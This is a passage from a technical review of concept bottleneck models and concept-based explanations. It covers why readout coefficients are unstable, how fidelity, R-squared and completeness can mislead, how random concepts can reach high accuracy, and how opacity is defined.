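| 0 | 1.28 | −0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.38 |
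| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Sharma and colleagues prove that a version of the VIF adapted to ridge regression can't exceed 1/(4α), so α = 0.025 is enough to keep it from exceeding 10. On the physics data, α = 0.1 greatly reduced both the coefficients' variation between resamples and their alternating signs, and the models still predicted well.

But the weights now depend on α. Between the first two rows of the table, the crown's weight changes by 40% while R-squared hardly changes, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the α that gives the right weights. With a very large α, the weights become proportional to each concept's own correlation with the target, and the regression no longer separates one concept's effect from another's. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpretation.

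### Which concepts a sparse readout keeps

The penalty that makes most CBM readouts sparse has this general form:

penalty = λ_1 · Σ_k |w_k| + (λ_2 / 2) · Σ_k w_k²

The method is called lasso when λ_2 = 0 and elastic net when both terms are used. Suppose two concepts have identical scores and their weights must add up to 2. The sum of absolute values is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, so lasso can return either. The sum of squares is 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so elastic net gives both concepts the same weight.

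When two concepts are similar but not identical, lasso tends to keep the one that correlates slightly better with the target. In the forehead-and-crown example, lasso gives the crown a weight of exactly 0 for any λ_1 of 0.02 or more. At λ_1 = 0.1, the forehead's weight is 0.50. Adding λ_2 = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.24 for the forehead and 0.14 for the crown. If the two correlations with the target were swapped, lasso would keep the crown and drop the forehead. Sampling error can cause such a swap when the correlations are close. If the true correlations were 0.60 and 0.59, about one in five samples of 200 photographs would put them in the wrong order. The mechanistic CBM's readout should behave much like lasso because its penalty is almost purely an absolute-value penalty.

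A concept with a zero coefficient may therefore still be relevant. The crown alone accounts for 30% of the variance in the target, compared with 36% for the forehead, and it gets a zero only because the forehead is also on the list. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) explain in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that a zero establishes that the concept adds no information about the readout's output once the scores of all the other concepts are known. In their example, a prediction of "dog" may be independent of "stick" once "tail" and "paws" are known, even though sticks and dogs often appear together.

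### Explanations that change with the dataset

Resampling tests stability within one dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the dataset changes. They studied four published methods: NetDissect, which labels individual neurons with concepts; TCAV; concept bottleneck models; and IBD, which splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. They also built a baseline that uses lasso-type logistic regression to predict a model's output from human concept labels.

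The baseline, NetDissect and TCAV each gave different explanations of the same scene classifier when the labeled images came from the Pascal dataset instead of ADE20k. The baseline explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. NetDissect gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons, or 69 by the count in the paper's supplement. For TCAV, the two directions learned for each of 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, even though both sets of directions detected their concepts well.

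The datasets differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed. In the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, the researchers retrained only the classifier's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the classifier's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions on 76% of ADE20k images and 64% of Pascal images, so even the model's full set of features recovers its behavior only in part when fitted on images the model wasn't originally trained on.

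The baseline's coefficients belong to a surrogate fitted to another model. A finished CBM's coefficients can't change in this way, but building a post-hoc CBM from different example images could change its scores and readout.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the swap between ADE20k and Pascal for 50 kinds of scene and 730 concepts. With lasso on human labels, important concepts moved by an average of 41% of the ranking, or about 300 places. TCAV did no better, and with two methods adapted from post-hoc CBMs, the average moves were 32% and 33%.

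Sampling noise is easier to reduce. TCAV finds a concept's direction by separating its example images from randomly chosen ones. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of that direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may still fluctuate, because it counts the images on which the concept has a positive effect, and effects near zero can change sign from run to run. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation.

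Some parts of a concept-based pipeline are quite stable. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in hospital, keeping the learned concepts fixed and retraining only the component that ranks them. The rankings had a correlation of 0.87 across five random seeds.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

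Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the assumption behind concept-based explanations that a model recognizes concepts, such as a bed, before it infers the class, such as a bedroom. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on a network's features and measured average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts used to explain scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves. On CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The top five concepts in IBD's explanation of "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom".

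They argue that an explanation can be correct only if the concepts it uses are easy to learn. The two CUB figures aren't fully comparable, because the species figure comes from a CBM trained on CUB and the attribute figure comes from linear classifiers on the features of a general ImageNet network. A CBM's fine-tuned encoder should predict the attributes better. Difficult concepts also affect the coefficients, because a readout trained on the encoder's scores can shift weight away from concepts that the encoder measures poorly.

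### How many concepts people can use

The paper's third part is a study with 125 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Those in the concept groups looked at a photograph, marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it showed, and saw the resulting explanation scores for four classes. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead. The researchers used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the model's actual prediction.

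| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participant's marks gave the model's class the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

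Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, but the evidence for that exact number is weak. Accuracy was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and no one did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the limit rests mainly on stated preferences and the drop in recognition. The advantage over example images is also uncertain, because each group had 25 people and results varied so much that each average could be off by about 10 points. Even so, a dense bird readout has 112 coefficients per species, far more than these participants handled well.

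### Intervals, groups and ranges

The simplest remedy is the bootstrap, which refits the readout on many random samples drawn with replacement from the training data and reports the range of each coefficient. For a sparse readout, it also helps to report how often each concept gets a nonzero coefficient across the refits. With class-level labels, the resampling should draw whole species, because more photographs of the same species add no new concept vectors, and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A bootstrap can't show how the coefficients would change with different labels or a different dataset. A coefficient can also be misleading even when its interval is narrow, as the large-sample weights of opposite sign in the physics data show.

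Piratla and colleagues use a Bayesian method that accounts for the uncertainty by giving each weight a mean and a variance. It pulls a weight more strongly toward zero if the concept's score is unreliable. In the swap between ADE20k and Pascal, the method reduced the average shift from 41% to 19% of the ranking. It also kept the relevant concepts near the top after the researchers added 50 irrelevant animal concepts to a list for telling cars from planes. Part of the gain in stability comes from giving almost no weight to concepts that are rare in a dataset, which can hide a concept the model uses. The method also depends on how well CLIP recognizes each concept.

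Another remedy is to report correlated concepts as a group. Readouts A and B disagree completely about the forehead and the crown, but the two coefficients add up to 2 in both. In a least-squares fit with a correlation of 0.975, the variance of that sum is about a twentieth of the variance of either coefficient alone. *Path Weights in Concentration Graphs* (2019) describes a version of the VIF for groups, introduced by Fox and Monette in 1992:

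VIF of group A = |Ω_A| · |Ω_B| / |Ω|

Here Ω is the correlation matrix of all the concepts, Ω_A and Ω_B are the parts for the group and for the remaining concepts, and the bars denote determinants. If the forehead and crown are uncorrelated with everything else, their group has a VIF of 1, although each has a VIF of 20 on its own. However, "blue head" can't be used to answer a question about crowns.

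Researchers can also train several models of nearly equal accuracy and report how their reliance on concepts differs. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained sets of ten CBMs and kept those whose combined task and concept error rates were within 3 points of a reference model's. They found each model's ten most important concepts using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and counted the different concepts across the set. The count would be 10 if every model had the same top ten.

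| Dataset | Different random seeds | Trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 43 | 59 |
| CUB | 51 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |

Changing only the random seed brought dozens of different concepts into the top ten. The larger counts come from models that Feng and colleagues trained to produce dissimilar concept scores, so those counts show how much good models can diverge, not how much they usually do. In both columns, the models differ in their encoders as well as their readouts, so the counts don't isolate the instability of the coefficients. Having several good models to choose from also makes it easy to pick the one with the most appealing explanation. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole set of models.

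### Testing whether a concept matters

Teneggi and Sulam replace weights with statistical tests on a black-box model's predictions. One test checks whether the predictions are related to a concept, and another checks whether they are still related once the other concepts are known. Each test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the concept doesn't matter. The stake starts at 1 and grows when the data contradict the hypothesis. If it reaches 20, the concept counts as important. A concept that doesn't matter has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Concepts that reach 20 sooner rank higher.

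They compared the rankings across eight vision-language models on animal photographs, using a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Agreement was 0.50 for the tests without the other concepts, 0.46 for the tests with them, and 0.36 for rankings by the weights of sparse linear readouts. The improvement is modest, given the spread of about 0.2 around each figure.

These tests have trouble with the same concepts that make coefficients unstable. A test of whether the crown matters once the forehead is known needs a reliable estimate of how crowns vary among birds with the same forehead, but few photographs show a blue forehead without a blue crown. With too little data, the test will usually fail to identify the crown as important. Like a zero coefficient, that result isn't evidence that the crown is irrelevant. In an experiment with colored digits, 100 images were too few even to rank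 a digit that mattered above one that didn't.

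## What accuracy, fidelity and R-squared measure

Papers on concept-based models usually support their claims with a statistic of fit, such as accuracy, fidelity or R-squared. Each statistic compares two sets of values over many test inputs. The same statistic can measure different things in different papers, because some researchers compare a model's outputs with the true labels and others compare them with a second model's outputs.

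### What each statistic compares

| Statistic | Quantity tested | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A model's predicted labels | True labels |
| R-squared on the task | A model's numerical outputs | True values |
| Fidelity | A surrogate's predicted labels | Labels predicted by the model it imitates |
| R-squared on a model | A surrogate's numerical outputs | Outputs of the model it imitates |
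| Explained variance of activations | Features rebuilt from a shorter or sparser code | The backbone's original features |
| Completeness | Accuracy attainable from the concept scores | Accuracy of the original model |

For N test inputs, with true labels y_i, a model's predictions ŷ_i and a surrogate's predictions ŝ_i,

accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i], fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŝ_i = ŷ_i]

Fidelity limits how far the two models' accuracies can differ. If a black-box model is right on 80% of photographs and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 70% and 90%. Accuracy is a weaker guide to fidelity, because two models that are each right on 80% of photographs may agree on only 60% if they never misclassify the same one. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that a CBM makes the same decisions as the black-box model, let alone that it makes them for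 the same reasons.

For numerical outputs, researchers use

R² = 1 − Σ_i (t_i − p_i)² / Σ_i (t_i − t̄)²

where p_i is the prediction, t_i is the target (a true value or another model's output) and t̄ is the average target. A perfect match gives 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. R-squared also depends on how much the target varies in the test set. A mean squared error of 0.04 gives an R-squared of 0.96 when the target's variance is 1, but only 0.60 when the test set covers a narrower range with a variance of 0.1.

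The explained variance of activations applies the same formula to feature vectors, using the squared distance between the original vector a and its reconstruction â. A high value doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction keeps the information needed for the task. If background brightness accounts for 99% of the variance in the features and crests for 1%, a reconstruction that keeps only the brightness scores 0.99 but contains no information about crests.

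To check for this, researchers feed the rebuilt features into the original model and measure how much of its performance survives:

recovered loss = 1 − [L(â) − L(a)] / [L(0) − L(a)]

L is the model's prediction loss, and L(0) is its loss when every feature is set to zero. De Santis and colleagues, who built the mechanistic CBM, report that their bird autoencoder recovered 89.5% of the loss and 98.4% of the accuracy. These figures describe the autoencoder's activations before anyone named them. The all-zero baseline also makes high percentages easy to reach. If the loss were 0.9 with the original features and 5.3 with zeros, recovering 89.5% would still leave a loss of 1.36, about 50% higher than the original.

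### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a model's accuracy a set of concept scores can preserve:

η = ( max_g P[y = ŷ(g(c(x)))] − r ) / ( P[y = ŷ(a(x))] − r )

Here c(x) is the list of concept scores and a(x) is the backbone's feature vector. The function g maps the scores back to the feature space, ŷ is the label the rest of the network computes from a feature vector, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network's accuracy is 80%, random guessing's is 0.5% and the best g gives 70%, the completeness is 69.5/79.5, or 87%.

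Yeh and colleagues present completeness as a measure of how well concepts account for a model's prediction behavior, but their formula compares both the network's predictions and the concept-based predictions with the true label y. A concept set can therefore score 100% while its predictions differ from the network's on many photographs, as long as both are right equally often. This score also differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which is a ratio of mutual information and doesn't depend on any network.

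The formula doesn't refer to the concepts' names. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes this easy to see in the case of one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no model. With the model's own prediction h as the target, and "yes" and "no" coded as 1 and −1, the main term becomes

1/2 + 1/2 · Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ)

If half the photographs show a crest, and the model answers "cardinal" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest, the two averages are 0.8 and −0.6. The term is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. The term uses absolute values, so a detector that reports "crest" exactly when there is none also scores 0.85.

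Yeh and colleagues divide completeness among the concepts using ConceptSHAP, which gives each concept its average gain in completeness over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Suppose "blue forehead" and "blue crown" each give a completeness of 0.8 alone and 0.8 together. Each adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.4, whereas a sparse readout might arbitrarily give one of them a coefficient of zero. Like the completeness score, ConceptSHAP values don't depend on what the concepts are named.

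### How a readout undoes a random projection

High accuracy is possible even when the concept scores have no meaning at all. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive this for a post-hoc CBM on a frozen backbone whose original classifier computes its logits as W_g · a. They replace the concept vectors with random ones and show that a suitable readout recovers the original logits exactly:

1. Assume that the feature vectors, which have d entries each, all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then a = Uz, where z has only m entries and U is a fixed matrix.
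2. Draw K random vectors and make them the rows of a matrix P. The "concept scores" are c = Pa = (PU)z.
3. If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1. A matrix (PU)† therefore exists that reverses the multiplication, so z = (PU)† c.
4. The original features are a = U(PU)† c.
5. A readout with coefficients W = W_g U(PU)† therefore gives Wc = W_g a, the black-box model's own logits.

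A small case shows what the resulting explanation would look like. Let each feature vector have three entries, z_1, z_2 and z_1 + z_2, and let the black-box model's logit for "cardinal" be 8z_1. The random vectors (1, −1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) give the scores

c_1 = 3z_1 + z_2, c_2 = z_1 + 3z_2

Then 3c_1 − c_2 = 8z_1, so a readout with coefficients 3 and −1 reproduces the logit for every photograph. If someone had labeled the two scores "crest" and "long tail", the explanation for cardinals would be "crest: 3, long tail: −1", with perfect fidelity to the black-box model.

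Srivastava and colleagues proved earlier that the expected error of random projections falls to zero as K approaches d. The new derivation requires only K ≥ m, and m can be far smaller than d when the features are redundant. It assumes that the features lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace. If they lie on a curved m-dimensional surface instead, the number of random vectors needed to preserve distances grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d, and undoing the projection may require a nonlinear readout. Real features fit either description only approximately.

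Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random vectors on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of artificial images, training only a readout with a sparsity penalty. As they added vectors, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the features with less error. CBMs with meaningful concept lists did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors. Accuracy shows that the scores preserve information about the label, but random scores do too, so it gives little reason to believe that the "crest" score tracks crests.

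### Replacing the trained readout with a fixed rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured concept meaning directly on Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple objects such as a red striped square. Each object's shape, color and texture together determine its class, so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. They trained the concept scores in several ways and predicted classes from each set of scores twice, once with a readout trained on those scores and once with the fixed correct rule. Random guessing among the 36 classes is right 2.8% of the time.

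| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained readout | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
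| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained readout is almost perfectly accurate in every row, so its accuracy can't show whether the concept scores match their names. The fixed rule's accuracy falls to 21% for concepts learned from visually different images and to 4% for concepts learned from the object detector's labels.

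Average concept accuracy can mislead too. It is 85% with labels from the detector, Grounding DINO, which is higher than with CLIP's labels, yet the fixed rule does far worse with the detector's labels. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and rarely recognized these concepts in geometric shapes on a white background. Almost always predicting "absent" gives high accuracy for an uncommon concept, because the concept usually is absent, but those predictions can't be used to identify the object.

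The fixed rule can also penalize harmless differences. A score may order the images correctly but use a different scale or cut-off, which a trained readout would rightly correct. The result of 21% therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from scores that have the wrong meaning and how much comes from poor calibration. Both matter to a user who reads the score as a probability or overwrites it.

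The row with label noise shows that the effect of labeling errors depends on more than their number. Random errors largely cancel over many images, but the encoder learns consistent ones. For example, if a labeling model marks "boat" wherever it finds water, the encoder learns to score water instead of boats.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two checks that don't use task accuracy. For concepts learned from other images, they train a classifier to distinguish those images from the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. This estimate correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test with real bird photographs. It requires no concept labels for the task images.

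For labels from another model, they measure both the size of the labeling errors and how strongly those errors correlate with the backbone's features. The correlation alone is a poor guide. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO would be the best of the three by this measure, but its labels led to the 4% result.

### Random words as concepts

Random vectors have no names, so they can't be used to test how much a concept's wording contributes. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing every concept with a phrase combining "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". The annotation models then annotated the photographs for these phrases as they would for real concepts.

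The results depended on which photographs the annotation model saw. Srivastava and colleagues' detector searches for a concept only in photographs of the class that concept is assigned to. With these class-tied labels, a model using random words as concepts reached about the black-box model's accuracy with just one or two contributing concepts per decision.

When the detector searched every photograph instead, accuracy dropped for both random and real concepts, and the real concepts did slightly better than the random ones at high sparsity. The mechanistic CBM had a clear advantage over random words when three to five concepts contributed, but it lost most of that advantage by about ten concepts.

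Sparsity weakens the effect because undoing a projection usually takes many coefficients. In the example with two random scores, the readout needed both to isolate z_1. With only one coefficient, it would get a mixture of z_1 and z_2. With m dimensions, it generally needs about m nonzero coefficients per class, so a limit of five coefficients prevents most of the reconstruction. A sparsity limit can't prevent the problem when labels are class-tied, because a single concept then identifies the class.

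A model's accuracy is easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of an equally sparse model that uses random words as concepts, since the difference is roughly what the real concept names add. This baseline is imperfect because an annotation model given "bird pizza" may mark something visible and consistent, such as round orange patches. De Santis and colleagues note that random-word models remain much more accurate than guessing even when sparse, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

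### Fitting a model and fitting the task

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still perform poorly at the model's task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the true costs and another to the network's outputs.

| Model | R-squared on the network's outputs | R-squared on the true costs |
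|---|---|---|
| Neural network | | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but it predicts costs less well than a linear model that never used the network. This is possible because the surrogate's errors in matching the network can add to the network's own errors. The network's R-squared on the true costs is 0.87. If its outputs vary as much as the true costs do, the surrogate's R-squared on the true costs could be as low as 0.59. The surrogate's typical error can be as large as the sum of the two errors, √0.13 + √0.08 = 0.64 standard deviations, and 1 − 0.64² is 0.59.

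Eshbaugh attributes the result to the nonlinear parts of the network, which give it an advantage over linear models and which the surrogate misses. This explains the drop from 0.87 to 0.78 but not the further drop to 0.67, since the directly trained linear model misses the nonlinear parts too. With enough data, the best linear fit to the network's outputs equals the best linear fit to the true costs plus the best linear fit to the network's errors. If the errors had no linear pattern, the two linear models would be identical. Taken at face value, the difference of 0.11 means that a linear pattern makes up 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13. Good training would normally remove such a pattern, so part of the difference may come from incomplete training or the particular data split. The distinction between fitting the network's outputs and fitting the true costs doesn't depend on this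 case, but a drop this large may be unusual.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in areas with middle incomes, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and tested both in areas with extreme incomes. Errors are root mean square errors.

| Test data | Surrogate's R-squared on the network | Network's error on true prices | Surrogate's error on true prices |
|---|---|---|---|
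| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate imitates the network equally well at middle and high incomes, yet it predicts prices worse than the network in one group and better in the other. The network's predictions got worse at high incomes, which a statistic that compares the surrogate only with the network doesn't measure. Eshbaugh attributes the low R-squared of 0.289 to strongly nonlinear behavior at low incomes. A narrower range of predicted prices could also be partly responsible, because it lowers R-squared even if the errors stay the same size.

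### Surrogates that inflate fidelity

Fidelity also depends on the complexity of the surrogate, the model that converts an explanation's concept scores into predictions so that they can be compared with the network's. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja study methods that explain an existing network by finding concept vectors and assigning each an importance for each class. They argue that the surrogate should be as simple as the calculation a reader would do and use the displayed importances, and that the fidelity measure should count errors on all classes.

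The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues fails all three requirements. In practice, its function g is a trained two-layer network, here with a million parameters, that rebuilds the features from the scores and ignores the importances. The alternative that Kumar and Ahuja propose, SURF, has nothing to train. It computes each logit as

logit_r = Σ_k α_rk · c_rk

where c_rk is the score of the k-th concept found for class r and α_rk is its stated importance.

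They compared the measures on an image classifier using explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation was the weights of the classifier's own last layer. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concept vectors as well. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the classifier's.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
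| Trained network, as in the completeness score | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Untrained reconstruction of the features, from an older method called ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The trained surrogate matched the classifier on 97.6% of images from a random explanation. As in the earlier random-projection case, the random scores preserved most of the features, and the surrogate learned to rebuild them. It matched on only 9.0% from the perfect explanation, which looks like a training failure, because those scores determine the classifier's output exactly. A version trained with a different loss matched on about 6% in all three cases. Better training would raise the match rate for the perfect explanation but wouldn't lower it for the random one, and the completeness formula uses the best possible g.

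The SURF row also shows the weakness of comparing only the top class. With random importances, agreement is still 97.5%, although the explanation now gives wrong weights to every concept. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also measure the distance between the two sets of class probabilities,

distance = 1/2 · Σ_r |p_r − p̂_r|

which runs from 0 to 1. If a classifier gives 84% to cardinal, 13% to tanager and 3% to blue jay, and the surrogate gives 40%, 35% and 25%, they agree on the top class but their distance is 0.44. With random importances, the average distance was 0.86.

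Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven published methods, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a distance of 0.20 and 99.2% agreement on the top class. ICE had nearly the same agreement, 98.9%, but a distance of 0.63. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. However, the distance can be large merely because an explanation's logits are all too small by the same factor. Such an explanation ranks the classes correctly but gives the wrong probabilities. SURF also applies only to explanations of a network's last layer.

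A CBM with a linear readout needs no surrogate for this step, because the readout computes the prediction. The readout's fidelity to the model is therefore 100%, regardless of how the concepts are named.

### Predictors built from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, apply a similar principle to models of tabular data. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from the explanation alone. They convert each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each value, and add up the readings for a new input:

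g(x) = b + Σ_j c_j(x_j)

Here c_j is the curve for feature j, and only the constant b is set using the target. Selbæk and Hammer report the R-squared of g on new data separately for two targets, the model's outputs and the true outcomes.

The researchers tested four methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average prediction when one feature takes each of its values in turn. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in prediction over small steps in a feature. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, and LIME fits a small linear model around each input. The table shows R-squared measured against the model's outputs, averaged over 13 real datasets and four types of model. For the "shuffled" column, they scrambled the values along each curve. For the last column, they fitted a new coefficient to each curve instead of simply adding the curves up.

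| Explanation | Curves added up | Shuffled | Coefficients fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Scrambling the curves makes every predictor worse than a constant, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. Fitting one coefficient per curve removes most of the differences between the methods. LIME improves the most because its curves have roughly the right shapes but are too flat.

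Selbæk and Hammer ran a control experiment that shows how much a fitted step can contribute. They averaged the model's own predictions at each value of each feature, without using any explanation, and fitted coefficients to the resulting curves. The control scored 0.781, close to the explanations and above LIME. They emphasize that PDP, ALE and SHAP all did better than the control. The narrow margins are another reason to prefer the unfitted scores, since a flexible surrogate could add even more information that the explanation lacks.

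They also warn against a method of scoring SHAP whose result doesn't depend on the explanation's content. SHAP values for an input always add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction. The method predicts a new output by averaging these totals over nearby inputs, which amounts to averaging the model's predictions. Invented SHAP values with the same totals would therefore get the same score.

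Adding up one curve per feature can't reproduce interactions. The stairwell light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, so each switch's partial dependence curve is flat at one half. The sum therefore always predicts one half and has an R-squared of 0. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the summed PDP curves are the best possible additive approximation, and the missing variance is due entirely to interactions. This guarantee doesn't hold when features are correlated. PDP scored 0.005 higher than SHAP on artificial data with independent features, but SHAP scored 0.096 higher on the real datasets. The ranking therefore applies to ordinary correlated data, not to data in general.

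On the classification tasks, ROC-AUC measured how well each predictor ranked the true outcomes. The black-box models averaged 0.917, SHAP 0.895, PDP 0.890, ALE 0.870 and LIME 0.845. A linear model trained directly on the raw features reached 0.883, higher than both ALE and LIME. ALE matched the black-box models' outputs about as well as PDP did but was worse at predicting the true outcomes.

### What an average hides

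Even a statistic that uses the right target averages over inputs. For example, a model might output g(x) on 99% of inputs and g(x) + 2 on a random 1%, where g has a standard deviation of 1. A surrogate that always outputs g(x) would match the model exactly on the 99% and be wrong by two standard deviations on the rest.

Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The variance of the model's output is 1 + 2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.04. The surrogate's R-squared is therefore

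1 − 0.04/1.04 = 0.96

Other combinations of size and frequency can be just as hard to notice.

| Difference between model and surrogate | R-squared |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations on 0.1% of inputs | 0.996 |
| 5 standard deviations on 0.1% of inputs | 0.98 |
| 2 standard deviations on 1% of inputs | 0.96 |
| Random error of 0.2 standard deviations on every input | 0.96 |
| 5 standard deviations on 1% of inputs | 0.80 |

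An R-squared of 0.96 can therefore result from a small error on every input or a large error on rare inputs. The surrogate that misses the addition of 2 has an R-squared of about −3 on the affected inputs alone, because its squared error there is 4 and the variance is 1.

Accuracy and fidelity are both averages over a test set, so either can be high even when a model fails on an entire class. For example, if a test set has the same number of photographs of each of 200 bird species, a surrogate that disagrees with the black-box model on every photograph of one species, and on no others, has a fidelity of 99.5%.

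Reporting fit separately for each species would expose that failure, but it wouldn't expose a failure on a random 1% of inputs, because no grouping by species or concept would isolate them. Listing the largest individual errors would expose this second failure if the test set included some of the affected inputs. A test set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and one of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

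## Whether a good fit shows that a model is not opaque

Accuracy, fidelity and R-squared compare outputs, but opacity depends on what a given person can find out about how a model produces its outputs. We therefore cannot conclude from a good fit that a model is transparent, or from a bad fit that it is opaque, without further assumptions about who wants to understand the model and what they want to understand about it.

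### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

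People can differ over which elements are relevant. One mathematician may regard a step as part of a proof's justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. With a CBM, relevance also depends on what the person wants to know. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether the crest score affected a prediction needs the readout's coefficients. An engineer who wants to know why the crest score jumps on blurred photographs needs facts about the encoder. The same CBM can therefore be opaque to the engineer but not to the birdwatcher.

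*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) lists three reasons people can lack these facts, following a 2016 classification by Jenna Burrell. The owner may keep the model secret, which publishing the code would fix. The model may be public but require technical knowledge that a patient or defendant doesn't have. Or it may be so complex that even its developers, who know every weight, can't explain why it works, and publishing the code wouldn't help them.

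*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) and *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel) each divide transparency into three kinds. The last column shows how each kind applies to a bird CBM with a linear readout.

| Kind of transparency | Author | What a person can do or know | In a bird CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Lipton | Work through every calculation in a reasonable time | Possible for a sparse readout, not for the encoder |
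| Decomposability | Lipton | Give each input, weight and calculation an intuitive meaning | Possible for the readout if the scores match their names |
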